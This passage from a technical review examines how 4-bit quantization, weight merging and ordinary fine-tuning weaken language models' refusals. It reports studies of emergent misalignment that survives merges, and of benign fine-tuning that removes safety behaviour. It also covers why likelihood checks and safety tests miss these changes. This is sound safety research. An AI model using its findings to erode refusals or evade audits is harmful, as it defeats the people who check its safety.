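The random versions produced an average shift close to zero, and reversing the error reversed the estimated shift. Neither reversed shift differs significantly from zero by itself, but both differ clearly from the shift with the real error. If Llama generally refused more when disturbed, the random versions and the reversed error should also have increased its refusals. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

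These results don't show that rounding is worse than random noise of the same size. The six random versions of Llama had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real 4-bit copy was only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5 the distance was 2.8. With only six draws per model, rounding could still be another draw from a similar distribution, with a somewhat unlucky result. The three shuffled versions of Llama averaged −4.8, about half the shift from actual rounding, while the three Gaussian versions averaged +2.5. It would take far more draws to tell whether that difference is real.

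The random versions also give a crude estimate of mutational robustness. With a tolerance of 5 points, all six perturbations of Qwen2.5 were neutral, but only three of the six perturbations of Llama were. The average change can therefore be near zero even when robustness is around one half, so someone who makes a single copy may get one that isn't neutral.

Effects found by looking at many combinations of model and prompt set call for caution. Kaya first noticed the Llama shift on a separate set of 200 prompts, where it was −14.5 points and the Qwen3 4B shift was +10.0. Both shifts were smaller on the 400 new prompts, and the Qwen3 shift fell to +3.8, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

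### Why likelihood and test scores can miss a change

With half the rounding error, Llama's loss on reference text rose by only 0.005 nats per token, a 0.5% increase in perplexity, but the model complied 5.8 points less often. With the full error, the loss rose by 0.038 nats per token and compliance fell by 10.3 points. Half the error therefore caused about an eighth of the increase in loss but more than half of the drop in compliance.

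The quadratic approximation explains most of this. The reference text consisted of the original model's own replies, so the likelihood loss is close to the KL divergence introduced earlier, which has a slope of zero at the original weights and grows with the square of the error. The refusal rate has no such minimum there. A small step can raise or lower it, so for small errors

change in refusal rate ≈ gᵀE,

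where g is the slope of the refusal rate with respect to each weight. This term is proportional to the error and changes sign with it, as Kaya's results did approximately. If the error becomes ten times smaller, the change in refusals becomes ten times smaller but the likelihood loss becomes a hundred times smaller. A likelihood check therefore becomes less informative about refusals as the perturbation shrinks.

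The same reasoning may explain why 8-bit copies rarely shift. Their errors are about 17 times smaller, so an error in the same direction as Llama's 4-bit error would change compliance by only about 0.6 points, too little to detect with 400 prompts.

Likelihood was also a poor way to rank the formats in Kaya's tests. MXFP4 lost the most likelihood in every model but did not shift Qwen2.5 in the forced start. Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest shift. The Pythia experiment's tolerance, a rise of 0.5 in the loss, is 13 times the likelihood loss at which Llama's compliance had already fallen by 10 points. That experiment shows when a model starts to break, but its refusals can change long before then.

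Methods that choose codes to reproduce each layer's output have a related weakness, because they minimize output error without giving priority to safety. Wee and colleagues tested one of the best such methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and intermediate results at 4 bits. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell from 68.0% to 65.3%, while the score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe conduct, fell from 62.6% to 57.5%. The base model, before fine-tuning for chat, had scored 50.3%, so rounding undid about two-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. When the researchers added a term that pushes the quantized model's probabilities away from the base model's, the score recovered to 60.1%. Several studies they review report that rounding can also bring back behavior that training had suppressed.

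Even a safety test may fail to detect unsafe behavior. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, but human raters judged 37% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. The modified model could still identify safe answers but was less likely to give them.

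So far, examining a model's internal activity has not been a reliable way to tell whether its behavior has changed. Refusals in these models depend heavily on one direction in that activity, and Kaya found that rounding moved both models along it as expected. But several copies whose behavior had not changed also moved along it.

### Why audits disagree

Audits differ on whether rounding weights to 4 bits makes models less safe. The most alarming results are in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, an automatic measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ. All nine still fit this pattern after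 a second language model relabeled 11,470 replies.

The llama.cpp formats did much better in the same audit. When a language model labeled the replies, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in every copy with 4 to 8 bits, by up to 8 points at 3 bits, and by up to 16 points at 2 bits. AWQ and GPTQ copies changed by up to 57 points. The small changes at 4 bits agree with Kaya's finding that Q4_K_M shifted neither model. One 3-bit copy changed more on the separate refusal measure that showed the falls of 12 to 68 points, with refusals falling by 14 points.

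By contrast, Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Choosing words more randomly made individual decisions much less stable, but it did not systematically add to the effect of rounding.

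Differences between copies of the same model can explain part of the disagreement. On harmful requests, the refusal rates of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 1B were 62 and 68 points lower than the original's. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) rounded the same model to 4 bits with another method, NF4, and its refusal rate changed by only 0.4 points. Both studies used requests from AdvBench. A gap that large may come from something wrong with particular copies rather than from 4-bit rounding in general. The quality score of Kadadekar's two copies also rose by 8 points, which is odd.

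The safest quantization method depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues compared three 4-bit methods and found that QUIK was the safest for Llama 3.1 8B but the least safe for a Mistral model, for which AWQ was the safest.

The measured loss of safety also depends on test conditions. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that every quantization method they tried weakened safety, and more so at 4 bits than at 8. By their figures, the success rate of harmful requests on Llama 2 7B rises about 13 points, from 29.8% in the original to 42.4% in a 4-bit AWQ copy, when both are tested with the same randomness in word choice. Their tables compare the 42.4% with a rate of 0.3% for the original, which was measured with less randomness, and so overstate the increase.

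Abbas and colleagues examined how much of an apparent effect can come from measurement error. Errors that a test makes equally on the original model and the quantized copy can shrink a real difference but cannot create or reverse one, while errors that change with quantization can create or reverse a difference. For example, a program that looks for standard refusal phrases will report fewer refusals if the copy refuses just as often but words its refusals differently.

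Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, 4-bit rounding lowered refusals by 4.7 points, as measured by a phrase detector. After correction with human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 2.6 points. Changes within individual models were again larger than these averages. In one model, 28% of harmful requests changed outcome. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed on average, but rose by 22 points in one Qwen2.5 model and fell by 15 in another.

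The measured effect of rounding could reverse depending on how the researchers scored multiple-choice questions. On a test of whether SmolLM2 1.7B prefers a correct answer to a made-up one, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model had to pick a letter. This happened partly because rounding changed how strongly the models favored the first option.

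Some churn comes from rounding the intermediate results of the calculation, not the weights. One common 8-bit method rounds both, which made answers depend on which other questions the computer processed at the same time. Rearranging the questions changed up to 6.4% of answers. In two of six models, it changed more answers than switching from 16 to 8 bits had.

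## Merging the weights of two models

Averaging the weights of two models can produce a model that is far from both in weight space, but the merged model often works well, provided that both were trained from the same earlier model.

### The weighted average

Let w_A and w_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture. The simplest merge is

w(λ) = (1 − λ)w_A + λw_B,

where λ is model B's share, between 0 and 1. The software averages each weight with the weight in the same position in the other model. At λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.54 in A and 0.48 in B becomes 0.51.

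If both models descend from an ancestor with weights w₀, we can write them as w₀ + a and w₀ + b, where a and b are the changes made since. The merge is then

w(λ) = w₀ + (1 − λ)a + λb.

The same formula applies to two adapters on one frozen base model. The ancestor's weights remain in full, and so does any change the parents have in common, because its two shares add up to 1. Changes found in only one parent shrink. If B is the ancestor, b is zero and merging only shrinks A's changes. Behavior rarely changes in proportion to the weights, so it may not follow the same arithmetic.

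### Why relatives merge and strangers usually do not

Researchers judge whether two models can be averaged by the loss barrier between them. This is the largest value, along the straight line from A to B, of

L(w(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(w_A) + λL(w_B)].

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an upper limit of KD²/8 on the excess loss at the midpoint, where D is the distance between the models and the curvature of the loss never exceeds K in size. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so this limit is usually low for models with a recent common ancestor.

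Independently trained models are far apart in weight space, and their neurons are in different orders. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU neurons, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other with incoming and outgoing weights of −1. The first neuron passes only positive inputs and the second only negative ones, so the network outputs whatever number it receives. Swapping the neurons doesn't change this function, but averaging the network with its swapped copy makes all four weights zero, so every output is zero.

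Training from scratch doesn't determine which neuron ends up with which function. Fine-tuning starts from neurons that already have functions, and Song and Zheng explain that the neurons mostly keep them, so averaging two models fine-tuned from the same starting model combines neurons with similar functions.

Reordering the neurons before averaging can help. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) connected large image networks this way with no barrier, but the method failed for narrow ones. Language models need more than reordering. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) tested pairs of independently trained Pythia models. For the pair with 1 billion weights, plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.60, enough to multiply perplexity by about 100. Aligning the models first to make their weights as similar as possible gave a barrier of 4.75.

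Li and Shen then used training to find rotations and rescalings of each model's internal activity that leave its function unchanged but lower the loss along the line. This cut the barrier to 0.23, or about a 26% rise in perplexity. The barrier remained much higher for OLMo 7B. Unrelated language models are therefore more closely connected than plain averaging shows, but finding the connection requires a search for these transformations. As with quantization, good text prediction does not guarantee that a merged model keeps its refusals.

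Very wide networks are an exception. According to Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, independently trained networks with thousands of neurons per layer can be averaged without reordering their neurons. Each model's weights barely respond to the other's internal activity, so both computations run side by side in the merged network. Averaging weakens the signal at every layer, so the experimenters have to rescale the output.

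### Comparison with sexual recombination

Before an animal or plant passes on its genes, the chromosomes from its two parents pair up and exchange matching stretches. This works within a species because the genes are in nearly the same order, as are the neurons of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. Averaging two unrelated networks is more like crossing distant species whose genes no longer line up.

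The comparison with sexual reproduction is weaker for what the offspring inherits. An organism inherits a gene whole or not at all, whereas a merged model receives a fraction of each parent's changes. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) likens this to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare favorable variant at every cross until it disappeared. Plain averaging likewise halves a weight change found in only one parent at each merge.

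Merging can still combine skills from different parents. Gilestro merged three adapters specialized in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With a base model of 7 billion weights, the merged models scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.81 for the best specialist. On harder versions of the tasks, the merged models only matched the best specialist, at 0.41. Sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50, so averaging the adapters had lost some of the parents' combined skills.

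Gilestro also tested what makes a merged model fail. Aligning the neurons of two small image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starts removed nearly all of the barrier between them. When the two classifiers had learned contradictory labels for the same images, the barrier was still about 0.50 after alignment. Gilestro found a similar result in language models by teaching pairs of adapters opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list with no direction specified. The merged models scored 0.02 to 0.16 on these requests, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25. Training specialists for longer on unrelated tasks did not cause this kind of damage.

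Across Gilestro's 39 pairs of adapters, merging did more damage when the parents more often gave different answers to the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45). The damage had no detectable relation to the distance between the parents' weights. This is consistent with Song and Zheng's formula, which gives only an upper limit on the damage. All the adapters shared a base model, so the result is little evidence about models that are much further apart.

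### What happens to misalignment in a merge

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied how merging adapters affects a harmful trait in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some adapters were trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. Both kinds also made the models give harmful answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment (covered in a later section). The researchers used a language model to judge the answers and calculated the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

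They merged the medical adapter either with the financial one or with a benign adapter rescaled to the same size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, where 100% means the weighted average of the parents' own rates if both were misaligned, or the medical adapter's original rate if its partner was benign.

| Base model and partner | 10% partner | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
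|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned models preserved 83 to 96% of their misalignment at every mixing ratio, although the two had been trained on different subjects. The formula explains this if both kinds of training changed the weights in a similar way, because averaging does not shrink a change that both models share.

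When the medical adapter was merged with a benign model, misalignment fell much faster than the adapter's share of the mix. In Qwen, a mix with 40% from the benign model kept 60% of the medical adapter's weight change but only 10% of the misalignment. Narrow margins between harmful and harmless answers could explain this, as they could explain the effect of random noise.

The harmful skill that the adapters had been trained on faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. At the same 40% mix in Qwen, the medical adapter kept 37% of its tendency to give harmful answers to medical questions, compared with 10% for general questions. Of the 28 combinations of four adapters and seven mixes, the narrow skill survived significantly better in 22, and the broad misalignment survived significantly better in none. An auditor who asked the merged model only general questions could therefore conclude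 that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they deleted all but a random 60% of the entries in an adapter's weight changes, Qwen kept about 30% of the narrow behavior, but the broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%. Keeping only the largest 25% of entries preserved 86% of the narrow behavior and 74% of the broad misalignment in Qwen's medical adapter, while keeping a random 25% preserved neither. The narrow behavior therefore survived deletion better, and both depended heavily on the larger changes.

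### Abilities that no merge could rebuild

Some abilities appear only when one model is trained on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One was trained to classify this activity, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks. The researchers tested whether each adapter could identify a secret word that another model was trained to conceal.

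The jointly trained adapter found the word in 23.7% of cases. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%, and the best merge of the two reached 12.6%.

Geometry explains much of this gap. Every weighted merge of two adapters lies in the plane through the base model and the two parents. For Qwen3 8B, the point in this plane closest to the jointly trained adapter captured only 37% of the squared length of that adapter's weight changes. On its own, the missing part scored 0% when added to the base model. When the researchers gradually added it to the closest point in the plane, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

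Gilestro's merges also beat their parents, but by combining skills that at least one parent already had. Finding the secret word depended on changes that neither parent had, so there were none for averaging to preserve.

### Evidence from whole models

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters. Averaging whole models would also change parts that their adapters never touch, such as the layer that produces the word scores. Results from experiments on whole models partly match theirs.

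Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, trained image classifiers on photographs with a small colored or patterned patch that indicated the correct label. The merged network could still use a patch that both parent models had learned, but when each parent had learned a different patch, it quickly lost the ability to use either. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) had already found that averaging makes models lose shortcuts that only one parent had learned.

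However, a trait found in only one parent does not always fade. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model to grade how harmful medical prompts are, and another to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two in equal proportions, using four methods. The merged models refused 81 to 85% of disguised harmful requests, close to the refusal model's 88%, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to 13% or less.

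Refusal training had moved each layer's weights four to five times as far as grading training, so half of the refusal change was still larger than the whole grading change. This difference in size does not fully explain the result, because grading still collapsed under three of the four methods when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal model's training data to match the grading model's. Refusal may be easier to preserve, because a model only has to decline, whereas grading requires it to choose among four levels. The experiment used only one pair of small models, which is not enough to establish the cause.

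### Between a base model and its aligned version

Merging an aligned model with its base model undoes part of the alignment training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured the effects at points between the two models. They were looking for models that are less overconfident than instruction-tuned ones, and mostly averaged the weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

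The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. On ToxiGen, a test of toxicity, higher scores are safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, so lower scores are safer. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| Instruction-tuned share | ToxiGen | WMDP | Following instructions | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error |
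|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1% | 39.8% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2% | 41.4% | 0.43 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5% | 43.2% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5% | 44.1% | 0.27 |
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4% | 42.4% | 0.02 |

Adding 10% of the base model's weights improved general knowledge and calibration and barely affected instruction following, but it erased about two-thirds of the gain on ToxiGen. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same mix lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. A developer who checked only accuracy and calibration would have considered both merges improvements.

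ToxiGen may exaggerate how abruptly toxicity changes. Its scores dropped suddenly, while instruction following declined much more gradually. Gemma also scored exactly 43.2 both as the base model and in merges with up to 30% of the instruction-tuned weights, and a model that gave the same answer to every item could produce such a constant score.

Hazardous knowledge changed little in either model. This makes sense if it comes mostly from pre-training, since both parents would then have it. Several Qwen merges were slightly worse than the base model on both tests, and the Gemma merges scored up to 2.6 points higher on WMDP. These are small exceptions to Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no merge was less safe than the base model.

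### Returning to the ancestor or fixing a shared trait

Merging moves a lineage back toward its ancestor when the partner lacks the changes the lineage has acquired. The partner can be the ancestor itself or a sibling that changed in other ways. This could limit drift, but it weakens useful changes along with harmful ones. It also helps only if the partner still has the behavior the developer wants to keep. For example, merging with an aligned ancestor can restore lost alignment, but a base model from before alignment training has none to restore, and merging with it removes what alignment the lineage has.

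Repeated merging can lower performance even when the models are capable. Gilestro ran three lineages of adapters for six generations, with each lineage learning one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged ended with an average score of 0.80. Those that merged every generation with a contemporary from another lineage fell to 0.27, while those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier scored 0.66. Hess and colleagues also found that merging successive versions of one network preserved more than merging siblings. An ancestor has fewer skills than its descendant but has learned nothing that conflicts with them.

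Merging models within a group cannot be relied on to remove a trait that every member has, which population geneticists call a fixed trait, because no parent supplies an alternative. Repeated merging also makes a group more uniform. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeatedly merging Mistral 7B models raised test scores at first, but the scores stalled as the models became more alike. The paper compares this to inbreeding. Adding a more distantly related model raised the best average score from 68.7 to 69.1.

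Merging can preserve a flaw that two models acquired independently. The medical and financial adapters became misaligned in separate training runs on different data, yet their merges kept most of the misalignment. A developer who merges models from several sources therefore cannot assume that their flaws will cancel out. It is safer to test the parents for shared flaws before merging, then test the merged model for both the broad behavior and the narrow skills its parents were trained on.

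## Ordinary fine-tuning and the loss of safety behavior

Fine-tuning often moves a model's weights much less than random noise that does no visible harm, yet it can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The direction of the change must therefore matter far more than its size. Researchers disagree about why ordinary training would move the weights in a harmful direction.

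### Measured losses from harmless data

In the best-known early result, from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers generated by a language model. After one pass through the data, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B.

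Newer models can lose more of their safety behavior after less training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca. Their smallest runs made five passes over 100 examples, or only 25 updates when training all the weights. A language model then judged replies to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The table also gives scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. LoRA is the most common kind of adapter.

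| Model and method | Harmful replies: original | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: original | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

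In the runs that changed all the weights, Llama's MMLU score fell 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who noticed even the 14-point drop would probably change the training settings. Refusals still declined much more than knowledge did.

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of safety behavior. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 additional safety examples and another on about 10,000. Both refused every HEx-PHI request at first. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first gave harmful replies to 85.7% of requests and the second to 59.6%.

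Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that many such experiments use arbitrary training settings. They trained LoRA adapters on tasks with checkable answers and kept the settings that gave the highest accuracy, as a developer would. They then sent each model 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. These are the results for GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset:

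| Model | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Safety barely changed in three of the models and improved greatly in the fourth. Across the experiments, harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and less common later. A model may therefore look less safe after a short run than after a complete one.

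*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model and dataset. It found that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of test could explain some of the disagreement. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K training made Llama 3.1 8B safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

A fine-tuned model can appear less safe because its replies have become incoherent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful replies rose to 48.7%. But models trained this way often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

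Adapters don't always protect a model either. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 100 GSM8K examples and had a language model score the fine-tuned models' replies to AdvBench from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen3 1.7B's average score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 when they trained all the weights. Llama 3.2 3B's went from 1.11 to 1.10 with LoRA and to 1.38 with all the weights. LoRA left Llama's score essentially unchanged on two of the three harmless datasets, although Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

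The choice of examples affects how much safety a model loses. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. Guo and colleagues instead trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, which reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The model gave harmful replies to 53% or 67% of requests, depending on the selection method, compared with 76% after training on random examples.

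### The landscape along fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with noise of the same size. They took the difference in weights between a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and the original, then rescaled it to the length of the Gaussian noise in their basin experiments. They tested the model at points along this direction for three kinds of fine-tuning.

The first fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version from the same developer. Chen and colleagues treat its training data as similar to the original data. Moving the weights in its direction gave nearly the same result as random noise, with a wide region in which the model stayed safe. The second model was fine-tuned with one pass through Alpaca, which differs more from the original data. Its safe region was narrower, and scores fell more steeply at the edge.

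The third model was trained for only ten steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and it learned to begin its replies with words of agreement. Safety collapsed quickly as the weights moved in this direction, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. A direction can therefore damage refusals without damaging other skills, unlike the worst-case directions described earlier, along which every score collapsed.

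Rescaling allows a fair comparison with noise, but it also moves the model far beyond the point where training stopped. The fine-tuning run mentioned earlier moved the weights by 3.14, and that change would have to be multiplied by about 27 to match noise with σ = 0.001. The curves therefore show how dangerous a direction is, not how much damage the actual run did. There was also only one run of each kind. The official version may have stayed safe because its developer included safety examples, rather than because its data generally resembled the original data.

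Two results for Llama 2 7B also suggest that the weights can move much farther in some directions than in others before the model becomes less safe. Peng and colleagues moved the weights from the chat model toward its base model and found that safety stayed level for the first part of the way. *AsFT* compared this line with perpendicular directions that harmful fine-tuning follows, and found that the model left its safety basin much sooner along the perpendicular directions.

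### The Alignment Instability Condition

None of this explains why harmless data would push a model in a dangerous direction. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, a random step barely moves the weights along them, as the earlier calculation showed. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can also avoid these directions at first, but that its path then curves toward them.

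Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H the Hessian of that loss. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safety, which measures how fast the model's answers to safety prompts change. Finally, let P be the projection onto the steepest directions of F, which keeps the part of a movement that lies along those directions and discards the rest. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

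1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. These have high curvature, and the curvature in all other directions adds up to very little.
2. The initial gradient almost misses these directions, so Pg is close to zero.
3. The path curves into them. The vector PHg, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, but the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, which is roughly the number of updates times their step size, the displacement is

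d(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term is a straight step along the initial direction, which misses the sensitive directions. The second term is the curvature of the path, which makes displacement along the sensitive directions grow as t². The harm to safety is proportional to the square of that displacement, so it grows as t⁴. If the initial overlap with the sensitive directions is exactly zero, the predicted loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8.

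A model with two weights, a and b, shows how fine-tuning can harm safety even if it doesn't at first change the weight that safety depends on. Suppose both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and safety depends only on b, with a curvature of 100. At the start, changing b doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training increases only a. Once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the loss, so training increases b too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. The harm to safety is half the curvature times b², or about 12.5t⁴, which is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the harm by 16, which could look like a sudden failure after a safe start.

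### Assumptions and evidence for the t⁴ law

The proof assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers to safety prompts, though Springer and colleagues say a weaker assumption is enough. It also treats training as a smooth path with infinitely small steps and covers only the early part of that path. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable, but this holds only for models and tasks that meet all three parts of the condition.

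Real gradients probably overlap at least slightly with the sensitive directions. If the initial overlap is ε, the straight part of the path contributes a displacement of εt, which is larger than the bend's γt²/2 until t = 2ε/γ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the bend's contribution becomes larger only after t = 0.02. Before then, safety loss from the overlap would grow as t². The paper's bound on the loss also has an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The t⁴ law therefore holds only if this error is negligible, as it is in the example with two weights.

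The law describes the likelihood of ideal answers, not the share of requests refused. The quantization experiments suggested that a refusal rate can change in direct proportion to a small displacement. Under this theory, the refusal rate could therefore change as t², and a developer might see the model refuse less often before the likelihood changed much.

The experiments mainly support the first part of the condition. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. This is some evidence for low-rank sensitivity, but an estimate averaged over 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any curvature, however many the true matrix has.

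They also calculated an overlap score, dᵀFd, from each fine-tuned model's actual weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the model more harmful. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients were similar to those of harmful data. Training on these examples raised the harmfulness score of Llama 3.2 3B to 3.70, but their overlap score was not clearly higher than those of harmless datasets. With LoRA, the overlap score was not clearly related to harmfulness.

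A high overlap score shows that the weights ended up displaced in sensitive directions, but not whether they moved that way from the start or curved toward those directions later. The main experiments don't measure the coupling γ or how safety loss grows over time, so the parts of the theory that explain the puzzle remain untested.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training. The useful and harmful changes overlapped most, and the paper found no evidence of a separate subspace for safety. Safety could still be sensitive to changes in a few directions, since those directions could also matter for other skills. But the result makes it less likely that developers can protect safety by blocking changes in a few directions without also obstructing useful learning.

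### The routing account

Guo and colleagues argue instead that a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it to turn those representations into refusals. In their account, harmless fine-tuning causes the loss of refusals by disrupting this connection, which they call routing, while leaving the representations in place.

They agree with Springer and colleagues that safety depends on relatively few directions. Averaged over layers, the steepest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. But they found that extra safety training flattened the safety landscape, reducing the largest curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased that curvature 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

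The flattening may only reflect the model's confidence in its refusals. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients of known refusals, using examples from the same dataset as the safety training. When a model is nearly certain of an answer, the gradient for that answer is close to zero, as in the overfitted image classifiers described earlier. When fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, their gradients grow again. The sharpening in the final layer could therefore be a result of the weakened refusals rather than their cause.

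To trace the choice between refusing and complying through the network, the researchers converted each layer's internal activity into word scores and compared the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew in the later layers, but the compliance signal grew more. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activity with the aligned model's activity for the same prompt restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance.

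That last result is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer's activity determines the word scores almost directly. Copying it from the aligned model should restore most of the margin even if the fault began much earlier. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on harmful data and could restore refusals from the middle layers too. They also found that these models still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, although base models without alignment training did so almost as well.

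Recovery from the damage is better evidence for routing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples did the same. Starting each reply with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama copy with the most safety training, without changing any weights. The model evidently kept much of what it needed to refuse. General test scores mostly did not fall after the recovery training, but they don't measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

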